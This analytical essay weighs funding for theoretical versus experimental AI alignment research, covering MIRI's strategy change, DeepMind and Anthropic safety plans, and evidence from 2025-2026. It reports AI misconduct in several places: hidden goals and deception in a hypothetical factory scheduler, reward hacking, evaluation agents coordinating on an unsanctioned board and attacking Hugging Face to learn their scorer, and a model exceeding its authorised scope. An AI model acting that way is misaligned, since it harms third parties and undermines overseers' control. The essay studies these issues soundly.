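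The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AGI seem closer and also made the public more willing to listen. Because both changed at once, it is unclear whether policy's improved prospects alone would have been enough to prompt MIRI's move. A reply from MIRI's side to comments on the 2024 strategy suggests that the belief that time was short was also necessary. Its writer relied on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would otherwise have been much less keen on government intervention.

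Pessimism can also favour policy directly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that theory is necessary and achievable, and a 60% chance that no research will succeed in time. Theoretical research can change the outcome only in the first case, but a lasting halt to AI development could prevent disaster in both. If ten percentage points move from the first case to the second, the value of theoretical research halves and the value of a halt stays the same. MIRI's growing pessimism about alignment would therefore have lowered the rank of its own research even if MIRI had remained certain that theory was necessary.

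### Would a halt make theory valuable again?

Some readers of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter found it odd that MIRI would seek extra time while giving up research that could use it. One asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not at least act as fiscal sponsor (the legal home through which donors can fund a project) for work on the problems that people would need to solve during it. Another thought the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, which is zero if either factor is zero.

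On the illustrative figures above, a ten-year halt starting now would raise s for a 15-year project from 0.31 to 0.68, more than doubling the value of theory. But a funder who gave such a halt only a 5% chance should raise s to 0.33. Someone can therefore campaign for a halt and still expect theory to finish too late. This reasoning is weaker for a donor who cares mainly about the worlds in which the halt succeeds, since a finished theory would do most of its good in those worlds.

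MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied in the same thread that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, including research that would be valuable only after a pause. He said its leaders did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations, though he personally thought it better for the team to exist than not. Another reason for Soares and Yudkowsky was their belief that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human cognition and then leave the problem to the smarter people who result. On that view, extra time does not help today's theorists much, because their low r is part of the problem.

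Lisa Thiergart dissented from the strategy in a note to it. She expected research to be MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and use its experience in agent foundations to support safety standards. She also thought MIRI would have more effect by influencing AI companies and scientific opinion than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Following her advice would reduce the conflict between research and policy, because MIRI would choose research that regulators could use.

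### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

David Manheim, who co-wrote the earlier paper on arguments for MIRI's agenda, called it premature to conclude that timelines are too short for this kind of research. He pointed out that timelines are uncertain, and that a deadline of a few years assumes policy will fail to provide more time. Short timelines also make every other approach less likely to succeed, so a funder should not reduce s only for theory. The table of project lengths supports him, although it also shows slow projects lose the most.

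His more original argument is that the deadline for a theory of alignment may be later than the arrival of AGI. Ordinary alignment methods and human oversight might keep the first AGI systems in check for a decade or, optimistically, two. Those methods would then fail on superintelligence, but a theory that arrived before that point could still be decisive. If he is right, an extra ten years would help the slowest research most. Yudkowsky would not accept this argument if he expects the first systems above human level to be lethal, so the two sides disagree about what happens after AGI as well as about when it arrives.

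Manheim also argued that theory takes little away from other agendas, because work on language models did not lack money and many people suited to mathematics would be less useful in machine learning. He conceded that theory was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to take resources from work that is critical in the coming decade. His argument supports some funding for theory, but experiments could still keep the larger share.

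His claim that theory already informs experiments met the strongest resistance. Commenters complained that he gave no examples, and one said a few good ones would fully establish it. Manheim offered two. He said that much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network's parts compute, responds to earlier worries about deceptive AI. He also thought that research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues the wrong goal outside its training conditions, grew from work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. A critic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was conceptual, not mathematical. Manheim thought this definition of "mathematical" was too narrow, but was happy to call the work "foundational conceptual research" instead.

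After the exchange, he has evidence that careful thinking about hypothetical agents can suggest useful experiments, but little evidence that theorems do. A funder persuaded by his examples might therefore pay conceptual researchers to work alongside experimenters and still refuse to fund a long proof. The distinction also affects the formula. If theory improves experiments, a theorist has some value even where experiments decide the outcome, and that benefit could arrive well before a complete theory.

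A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy questioned the evidence that alignment has low tractability. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter also argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly after long confusion, as when Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest that had kept other physicists looking for the ether. The commenter thought a solution within ten years was possible and wanted more people to develop independent approaches.

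The small sample limits what can be concluded from MIRI's disappointment. Suppose 15 people each had an independent 5% chance of success. All of them would fail 46% of the time, so their failure would only about halve the odds that each attempt had a 5% chance rather than no chance. If each had a 20% chance, all 15 would fail only 3.5% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against an easy breakthrough but weak evidence against a rare one. The evidence is even weaker if the attempts shared assumptions, because one mistaken assumption could make them all fail.

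One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, also judged its two lines of research very differently. The employee called the agent-foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" because it did a lot of good research and shaped how others discuss agency. The employee said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. If this is right, the case for parting with the agent-foundations team rests more on a shortage of time than on a poor record.

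### What the remaining theorists hope to deliver

Abram Demski, a member of the team that MIRI closed, decided to continue his research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he describes his main programme as "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. He wants two results from it but sets no date for either. The first is a set of conditions under which AI systems would choose to keep their safety properties as they change themselves or build successors. The second is an account of when people can justifiably trust an AI that may be more intelligent than they are and whose actions they cannot predict in detail.

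Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager in 2024, has moved in the opposite direction from her former employer. In January 2026 she began working full time towards technical alignment research (Duleba, 2026, *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*). She and John Wentworth work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds may arrive at the same high-level concepts. If they do, human concepts would be easier to find inside an AI. At the time of her post, she had spent more of the year studying than producing new ideas.

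Kosoy's research programme also continued outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, listed new infra-Bayesian work and looked forward to funding from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. In June 2026, Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026) that alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the alignment-theory group Timaeus were forming Sequent, a nonprofit with a broader theoretical and technical agenda of under-resourced research bets. Its founders share MIRI's worry about the pace of alignment research but have responded by starting more of it. They think that alignment "is not on track" and want techniques that justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems.

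### When researchers leave a field

In the two-agenda model, the value of one more theorist is proportional to f·tF/nF. Shrinking the field from 50 researchers to 40, with nothing else changed, raises the value of the next one by 25%. A 20% fall in tractability (tF) would cancel this gain. So departures raise the value of the next researcher only if tractability falls by a smaller percentage than headcount.

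Funders therefore need to know why people left. If researchers left because policy became more attractive, their departure is not evidence against theory, and the next theorist gains from their absence. If they left because their research proved slow, tF should fall as well. But a funder who has already lowered tF after reading their reasons should not lower it again because they left.

MIRI's decision may have barely changed the number of people working in the field, since some of its theorists carried on elsewhere, but it did reduce their funding. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no grant and was asking for donations on Patreon, a website for small regular payments. The field had become more neglected from a donor's point of view, and it may also have become harder for new theorists to enter, since they would have to compete with him for the same few grants.

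The model also exaggerates the effect when people really do stop working, because it uses headcount as a stand-in for past effort. Suppose 50 people have worked for ten years, or 500 person-years, and half of them then quit. The model would immediately double the value of the next researcher. If it used total effort instead, the value of the next person-year would not change that day. After another ten years, the total would be 750 person-years instead of 1,000, and an added year would then be worth a third more than if everyone had stayed.

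Secrecy complicates this, because unpublished insights can be lost when the people who had them leave. MIRI kept most of its results private after 2018, so the field may look more neglected, but a newcomer may spend part of their time repeating that work. Demski now doubts the policy for another reason. He thinks secret research is slower because it lacks the feedback available to public research.

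This kind of work may need only a few people. Soares believed that the relevant insights regularly come from small communities, citing Faraday and Maxwell. But even a tiny group needs someone who can teach. Duleba gets about a week of material from a few hours of Wentworth's explanations, and explaining is only a sideline for Wentworth. A grant that keeps one experienced theorist at work could therefore be worth more than a grant for a newcomer, though each counts as one person in the model.

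## Plans that assume one paradigm or several levels of difficulty

AI companies also have to choose safety research without knowing how AGI will arrive or how hard it will be to align. Google DeepMind has published a plan for a single route to AGI and intends to revise the plan if that route looks wrong. Anthropic's published strategy covers several degrees of alignment difficulty. Both leave little room for foundational work, for somewhat different reasons.

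### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. The plan focuses on systems at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Main evidence offered | Consequence for research |
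|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Computing power, data and better algorithms have driven progress, and all three can plausibly keep growing until 2030 | Develop methods that fit today's training |
| AI has no human ceiling | AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Use AI to help oversee AI |
| Timelines are uncertain | Forecasts vary widely, and some allow for AGI by 2030 | Prefer "anytime" measures, which developers could apply at short notice |
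| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models allow explosive growth once AI automates research | Automate safety research too |
| Progress is roughly continuous | Large jumps are rare in technology, and broad test scores rise fairly smoothly with computing power | Test methods on each generation of models and correct them |

Shah and colleagues claim only that runaway acceleration is plausible, and the evidence is mixed. They cite estimates of the returns to software research, where a value above 1 would let AI that does its own research improve ever faster. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.83. In other fields the middle estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. On timelines, they cite surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey,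 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year change between the last two surveys suggests that the timing is too uncertain to rely on any one date.

The first assumption matters most for ranking agendas, and Shah and colleagues defend it against two objections. One is that progress will stall. They reply that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. They also rely on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues of possible limits from electricity, chips, data and the minimum time each training step takes. It concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

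The other objection is that a new paradigm will replace the current one. Shah and colleagues answer that most of the money and expertise is already committed to today's methods, and that alternatives are riskier, would take longer to produce results, and don't look as promising. They concede that rising costs could make a cheaper alternative attractive, and that science has had many paradigm shifts. Their evidence covers only about five years, so it is much weaker support for a forecast about AGI in 2045.

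They define the current paradigm broadly, as the use of large amounts of computation and data for learning and search, with algorithms that make this more efficient. The definition includes AI agents built from language models with added tools, but excludes systems that barely learn and emulations of human brains. This breadth makes the assumption easier to defend but less useful for judging the value of experiments. A radically different way of training models could overturn some results on today's models and still belong to the same paradigm.

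### Treating the paradigm as certain

For the years up to about 2030, Shah and colleagues choose research much as someone certain of prosaic AGI would, though they do not claim to know that the paradigm will continue. They argue that nobody can design effective safety measures without a basic idea of how developers will build AGI, and that measures for today's methods must be ready in case AGI arrives soon. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also decrease. A paradigm shift would be worse, since many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

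Assuming a single paradigm by rounding p up to 1 is not enough to exclude foundational work. With the other starting values of the two-agenda model, raising p from 0.9 to 1 lowers f/e from 0.17 to 0.11, which cuts the relative value of a theorist by about a third. At p = 1, a theorist would still be worth more than an experimenter if the credence that prosaic AGI requires theory were above one third.

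The fields that Shah and colleagues leave out support this reading. They set aside agent foundations and the science of deep learning, which studies how neural networks learn and generalise. The science of deep learning is about the current paradigm, so doubts about whether it applies to AGI cannot explain its exclusion. Shah and colleagues say that neither field is mature enough for them to be confident that it will add value soon. They still think a leading developer should invest in both as longer-term bets outside its main plan, along with formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves). They do not apply maturity as a strict test, since they keep interpretability in the plan while describing it as "still quite nascent".

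The argument that a plan can be revised later works only for research that can still be finished in time. Suppose researchers recognise in 2031 that a new paradigm is taking over, and it leads to AGI in 2041. A five-year project started in 2031 would finish five years before AGI, so postponing it until then does no harm. A 15-year project would finish five years too late. It would have to start by 2026, while the current paradigm still looks secure. A funder who gives this scenario a 10% chance should value the project at a tenth of what it would be worth if the scenario were certain, but a funder who assumes the current paradigm will last would give it no value until 2031, when it is too late to start.

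Shah and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect gradual progress to give warning of new risks, and AI to speed up the research that deals with them. But they assume progress is continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, not calendar time, so if AI automates research, several years' worth of warning could pass in months. Their examples of tasks that AI could soon speed up are running experiments, creating datasets and modelling rewards, which mainly help empirical work. AI that can do original mathematics might shorten theoretical projects as well. They also grant that a large paradigm shift could break the continuity, in which case the warning their plan relies on could fail when it is most needed.

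The plan's reason for postponing research on "goal drift" weakened quickly. Goal drift is the risk that a system's goals will change as it learns new concepts while in use. The plan postponed this work because AI still seemed poor at that kind of learning, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It also advised researchers to keep monitoring the ability. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark in July 2026, 15 months after the plan appeared. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model's goals will drift, but it is a reason to look at the question again. Those 15 months would also have been too short to complete a five-year research project.

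Being able to revise a plan later is therefore a good reason to postpone short projects but not long ones. A single company can reasonably leave the long projects to others, but if every funder copied that company's priorities, nobody would start them.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's strategy depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. The company explains what it would do in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, but gives no probabilities for them.

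In the optimistic scenario, techniques such as training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies some of the feedback by following written principles, would largely suffice. The main remaining problems would be misuse, the effects of automation and shifts in international power, so Anthropic might put more effort into helping policymakers. The intermediate scenario covers a wide range of difficulty. At the easier end, Anthropic expects to make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it sees mechanistic interpretability as the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, it would use research mainly as evidence for stopping AI development. Anthropic also mentions a "near-pessimistic" variant, in which the world halts AI progress while it concentrates on safety research.

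Anthropic separates research that makes models safer from research that checks whether they are safe. The harder alignment turns out to be, the more it expects to rely on the checks. A reliable test for deception would be useful in all three scenarios, because it could confirm that a model is safe, catch a failure in time to fix it, or help persuade governments to halt AI development. Such research keeps much of its value even if Anthropic is wrong about which scenario is most likely.

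Behavioural tests cannot always distinguish the scenarios. A model that passes even very hard ones might be safe, as in a very optimistic scenario, or it might be deceiving its testers, as in one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic thinks interpretability could distinguish these cases, though with great difficulty. In terms of the two-agenda model, interpretability is valuable partly because it could reveal h.

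Anthropic says that theory has a place in AI safety, but it expects research grounded in experiments to have the most impact. It thinks the range of possible systems and failures is too large to explore by reasoning alone. It gives the example of researchers who long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck in poor solutions during training, but who were surprised by adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. This is a good reason to distrust untested predictions, but a weaker one in the near-pessimistic scenario, where the experiments done so far have not been enough. Anthropic calls for a collective research effort in that case but does not say how much of it should be theoretical.

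The preference for experiments is also clear in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), where members of its Alignment Science team suggest open problems to outside researchers. They want better measures of models' capabilities and alignment, and ways to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually produced its answer. They also suggest work on monitoring untrusted models, resisting attacks and overseeing AI more capable than its overseers. Researchers can study this last problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. An earlier experiment trained GPT-4 on supervision from GPT-2 to see whether GPT-4 would copy GPT-2's mistakes or do better than GPT-2.

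The team calls its list a "tasting menu", so a topic's absence would not mean that Anthropic had rejected it. But the team looked for research that can be done today and that developers will find useful for future systems. That criterion favours experiments, because a developer can adopt a working monitor much sooner than a partly finished theory of agency. In July 2026 Anthropic's website still carried the 2023 text of its core views, with its three scenarios and limited role for theory.

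Anthropic spreads its research over levels of alignment difficulty but not over routes to AGI. It expects progress to come from larger models and better training, and it considers access to leading models necessary for safety research. Google DeepMind also prepares for different levels of difficulty, but does so by trying to train aligned models and adding monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that training fails.

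### The ten-level scale

Three scenarios of alignment difficulty are too few to show which technique an additional researcher should work on. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (July 2023) divides the range of difficulty by which technique would be sufficient to align AI.

| Level | Technique said to suffice | Why simpler techniques fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding clearly bad objectives | They don't: models follow the common-sense meaning of instructions |
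| 2 | Careful training on human feedback | Crude instructions miss unusual situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback alone covers too few situations |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | Models learn to look good to human judges |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistants | People need AI's help to devise good enough oversight |
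| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings | Models can deceive even if feedback on their behaviour is perfect |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Models learn to evade the inspection too |
| 8 | Theory, developed in advance, of how models generalise | Abilities change too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9 | A new paradigm to replace deep learning | Even fundamental changes cannot make deep learning safe |
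| 10 | None | Alignment is impossible |

The follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), illustrates the middle levels with hypothetical systems. One answers accurately when somebody can check, but gives the answer its overseer would like when nobody can check yet, such as when it is asked whether a policy will raise the budget deficit. Better oversight, at level 4 or 5, could catch this. Another system schedules work in a factory but has a hidden goal of gaining more computing power. It produces excellent schedules for as long as necessary while it studies the network's security, and it avoids any lie that could eventually be discovered. No test of its behaviour would be enough, so researchers would have to use a level 6 approach and examine its internal workings.

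The levels correspond roughly to the four cases in the introduction. Ordinary engineering suffices at levels 1 to 3, iterated experiments suffice at levels 4 to 7, theory is necessary at levels 8 and 9, and no research succeeds at level 10. The theory needed at level 8 is an understanding of how learned models generalise, which could come from the science of deep learning as well as from agent foundations. At level 9 it is a design for a different kind of AI, which developers would also have to adopt.

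The boundary between levels 7 and 8 depends largely on whether progress is continuous. Following Nate Soares, Martin assumes that systems from level 8 upwards go through a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in ability that makes earlier alignment techniques obsolete. Very fast progress would not count as a sharp left turn if it stayed continuous inside the laboratory, because developers could still use each generation of models to help oversee the next. Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity rules out such a jump, so evidence for that assumption should make level 8 less likely and levels 4 to 7 more likely.

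Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a larger model went from guessing at a task to more than 90% accuracy in a single step. In the two they describe, that step involved roughly ten or more times as much training computation. This is reasonable evidence about abilities but weaker evidence about alignment, because a model's skill at deception could improve smoothly until it was just good enough to escape detection, and its behaviour could then change abruptly. Shah and colleagues consider such thresholds the best argument for future jumps, but expect them to have little effect overall.

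### Where an added researcher changes the outcome

If the true difficulty is level 6, better training on human feedback will not prevent a catastrophe, and a general theory of how models generalise will be unnecessary. An additional researcher changes the outcome by helping to complete a level 6 technique that would otherwise come too late. But techniques for higher levels build on those for lower levels, so scalable oversight may be needed at levels 5 to 7 as well as level 4. The value of working on it therefore depends on the total credence in levels 4 to 7, and is lower the more likely companies are to develop it anyway.

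Research below the necessary level can even do harm, by speeding up AI development and by hiding signs that a model is misaligned. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports Chris Olah's suggestion to promote safety methods just beyond those already in wide use. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that this suits someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy. Someone who thinks the difficulty is probably at the highest levels might do better to start there, since companies will improve the simpler techniques for commercial reasons. The main argument against starting there is that progress takes more resources at higher levels, and researchers have to study failures that they cannot yet reproduce except in simplified models.

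### Equal averages, opposite rankings

Two people whose beliefs about difficulty have the same average level can rank agendas in opposite orders. In the invented example below, one funder is fairly sure that alignment is moderately hard, and the other expects it to be either easy or very hard. For simplicity, both consider only levels 2, 5 and 8.

| Illustrative credences and values | Funder with one peak | Funder with two peaks |
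|---|---|---|
| Level 2, where ordinary engineering suffices | 10% | 40% |
| Level 5, where experiments suffice | 80% | 20% |
| Level 8, where theory is necessary | 10% | 40% |
| Average level | 5 | 5 |
| Value of an added experimenter | 80 | 20 |
| Value of an added theorist | 20 | 80 |

The values use the starting tractabilities and headcounts of the two-agenda model, so each percentage point of credence adds twice as much to the value of theory as to the value of experiments. The funder whose credence has one peak should value the experimenter four times as highly as the theorist, and the funder with two peaks should do the reverse. If credence moves equally from level 5 to levels 2 and 8, the average stays at 5, but the theorist becomes more valuable than the experimenter once levels 2 and 8 each have more than 25%.

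Someone who expects alignment to be harder on average can also prefer experiments more strongly. For example, a person who gives 60% to level 5, 5% to level 8 and 35% to level 10 has an average of 6.9. Neither an experimenter nor a theorist can help at level 10, so for this person an experimenter is worth 60 and a theorist 10.

The average is also a poor guide because Martin's levels, like the ratings in the expert survey, are only ordinal. He suspects that the step from 7 to 8 is especially large. Renumbering level 8 as 20 would raise the averages in the table to 6.2 and 9.8, but it would not change the values of the researchers, which depend only on how much credence each band of levels has.

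Possible harm matters more to the funder with two peaks. Suppose an added experimenter does good at level 5 but a quarter as much harm at level 8, by making unsafe systems look safe. The experimenter's value then falls from 80 to 77.5 for the funder with one peak and from 20 to 10 for the funder with two. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* attributes a two-peaked view to some alignment researchers and says it makes sense for them to put resources into theory. It describes work on near-term techniques as arguably neutral or better on that view, but the example shows that this depends on how much harm such work would do if alignment turned out to be hard.

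The level of difficulty also depends on what an aligned AI must be able to do. Automating cyber defence might require much simpler alignment techniques than safely building self-replicating nanotechnology. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to think the harder tasks will be necessary, because they see more danger from other developers' systems. Someone whose two judgements are linked in this way should put more credence on both ends of the scale than someone who treats them as independent.

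The difficulty of alignment also depends on the AI's design. Constitutional AI might be enough to align a language model but fail with an equally capable agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* considers an agent trained purely this way less likely to be easy to align, because its training optimises the whole system for one explicit goal. Both designs fit Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm, so a funder could be certain that the paradigm will continue and still not know whether the most likely difficulty is level 3 or level 8.

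## What the evidence says about each input

With the two-agenda model's illustrative starting values, theory is 0.17 times as likely as experiments to decide the outcome, and it ranks first only if that ratio is above 0.5. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the inputs behind these figures includes a great deal about what current models can do, but hardly anything about whether today's theory would apply to a different kind of AI.

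### The route to AGI

The main reason for a high credence in prosaic AGI (p) is that today's methods keep producing better models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* places the acceleration slightly earlier, in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. It notes that developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning at about that time.

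Developers achieved this by extending language models. But the index has no score that marks AGI, and it covers only abilities that somebody has built a test for. It could keep rising for years while AI still lacked something essential.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the upward trend is more credible than the exact figure.

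Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long favoured systems that learn to predict the physical world, for example from video. These would still be neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so even if he is right about language models, Google DeepMind's broad assumption that the current paradigm will continue could still hold.

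This matters because most empirical safety work now uses language models. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to AGI from language models, 40% to AGI from another kind of neural network and 10% to something else. On the broad definition, p is 0.9 and experiments rank well ahead of theory. If experiments on language models were useless for the other networks, p would in effect be 0.5, f/e would be 0.67 and theory would lead. If they were half as useful there, f/e would be 0.46 and experiments would stay narrowly ahead. A funder who takes LeCun's view seriously should therefore ask which experiments would still be useful for a network that isn't a language model.

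Automated research could also make a new paradigm more likely, since AI that does research cheaply can try alternatives to its own design. So far, automated research seems to rely on familiar methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce flaws in language models. Agents working on the same flaw mostly settled on one approach from the existing literature. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents' ideas became slightly less varied over time, even as scores rose.

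The agents produced more original methods when the researchers required it. In two further runs, an agent could use a method only if another model rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. In simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. These experiments were not a search for a new paradigm, because each method was trained for only about half an hour on one chip.

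If automated researchers find a new paradigm, they will probably be prosaic systems themselves. Experiments on prosaic systems would then help people decide whether to trust the AI that designs its successor, while theory might matter more for the successor. Automation is therefore a weak reason to lower p, but a better reason to expect that AI designs will change soon after AGI and that alignment methods will have to keep working when they do.

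Credences from about 0.5 to 0.95 seem reasonable for p, and this range includes the break-even point of 0.59. Someone who expects experiments to keep half their value after a paradigm change has a break-even point of 0.42, which is below that range.

There is almost no evidence on whether theory would carry over to a new paradigm (u), because no rival paradigm exists to test it on. One small agenda in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, called high-actuation spaces, is motivated by the worry that interpretability methods will fail if later AI runs on different hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain. Its researchers want to describe a system's goals in a way that does not depend on how the system is built. No one knows whether they can, so any value of u from 0.1 to 0.9 is defensible. With p at 0.9, f/e varies only between 0.12 and 0.22 across that range.

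### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The best evidence that experiments can align prosaic AI comes from the same work by Chen and colleagues, which mostly used small models. They chose ten flaws, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each flaw in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the earlier results, propose a method, train the model and send it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

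For all ten flaws, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

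The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Deception was also a favourable case. On sycophancy, two runs of the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The results also depended on people having built good tests. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

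A smaller test came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten flaws, using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for experiments, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on Epoch's index. The field now advances that much in less than two months.

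### What the 2026 incidents change

The ten flaws in that work appear in a single model over a few exchanges, but the most serious incident of 2026 involved many agents over several days. In July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

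OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Existing training had evidently not solved the problem, but OpenAI found it in testing before public release.

Both cases are strong evidence that ordinary engineering isn't enough for alignment. They are much weaker evidence about whether alignment requires theory, because we would also expect failures like these if it required a long series of experiments instead. The table shows, with illustrative figures, how someone certain of prosaic AGI might update on a serious incident.

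| Case | Credence before | Chance of such an incident in this case | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering suffices | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| Iterated experiments suffice | 27% | 60% | 34% |
| Theory is necessary | 3% | 70% | 4% |
| No research succeeds in time | 30% | 70% | 44% |

The credence that ordinary engineering suffices falls by more than half. But h, the credence that theory is necessary given that research matters, rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. For h to reach the break-even point of about 0.30, the evidence would have to be nearly four times as likely if theory is necessary as if experiments suffice.

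Good news can raise h for the same reason. If the success of automated researchers convinces someone that ordinary engineering is enough for many problems, their credence moves mostly out of the "experiments suffice" case. Moving ten points this way from the "before" column leaves 17% on experiments and 3% on theory, so h rises to 0.15. Alignment then looks easier overall, but the cases that need theory make up a larger share of what could still go wrong.

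Today's failures are also weak evidence because people can usually recognise them once they look. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but argues that researchers have met only the easy version of the problem, where they can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. With a system smarter than its overseers, they could lose this ability and then be unable to correct mistakes by trial and error.

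The Hugging Face attack is an awkward test of this view. Nobody could have read 70,000 messages as they were sent. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Yet METR could reconstruct much of what the agents did and why. Hubinger distinguishes long transcripts, where AI can help people find problems, from behaviour that humans cannot understand. The incident seems to belong to the first kind, so it supports better monitoring, which is empirical work.

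Hubinger's estimates also show how little good behaviour in current models can settle. In early 2024 he gave three ways in which a model might acquire bad goals, each with its own chance of being catastrophic:

- 5–10% for training on text alone, which he had cut to 1–5% by late 2025
- 10–15% for reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned "persona" the model learned from text
- 20–25% for extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where acquiring money and influence helps a model succeed

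He still considered long-task training the most worrying of the three risks, and thought developers had barely begun it. Experience had therefore reduced the smallest risk but left the largest almost untested. The Hugging Face agents' focus on the scorer looks more like reward hacking than the long-term pursuit of power that he fears.

Jan Leike of Anthropic says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that current alignment work is "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, but his range for existential risk from AI still starts at 5%.

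Better evidence about h would come from tests where researchers know the answer but the overseer doesn't. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. h should fall if such methods keep working as the gap between the models grows, and rise if they fail at the same point whatever researchers try, especially if the failures follow a pattern nobody can explain.

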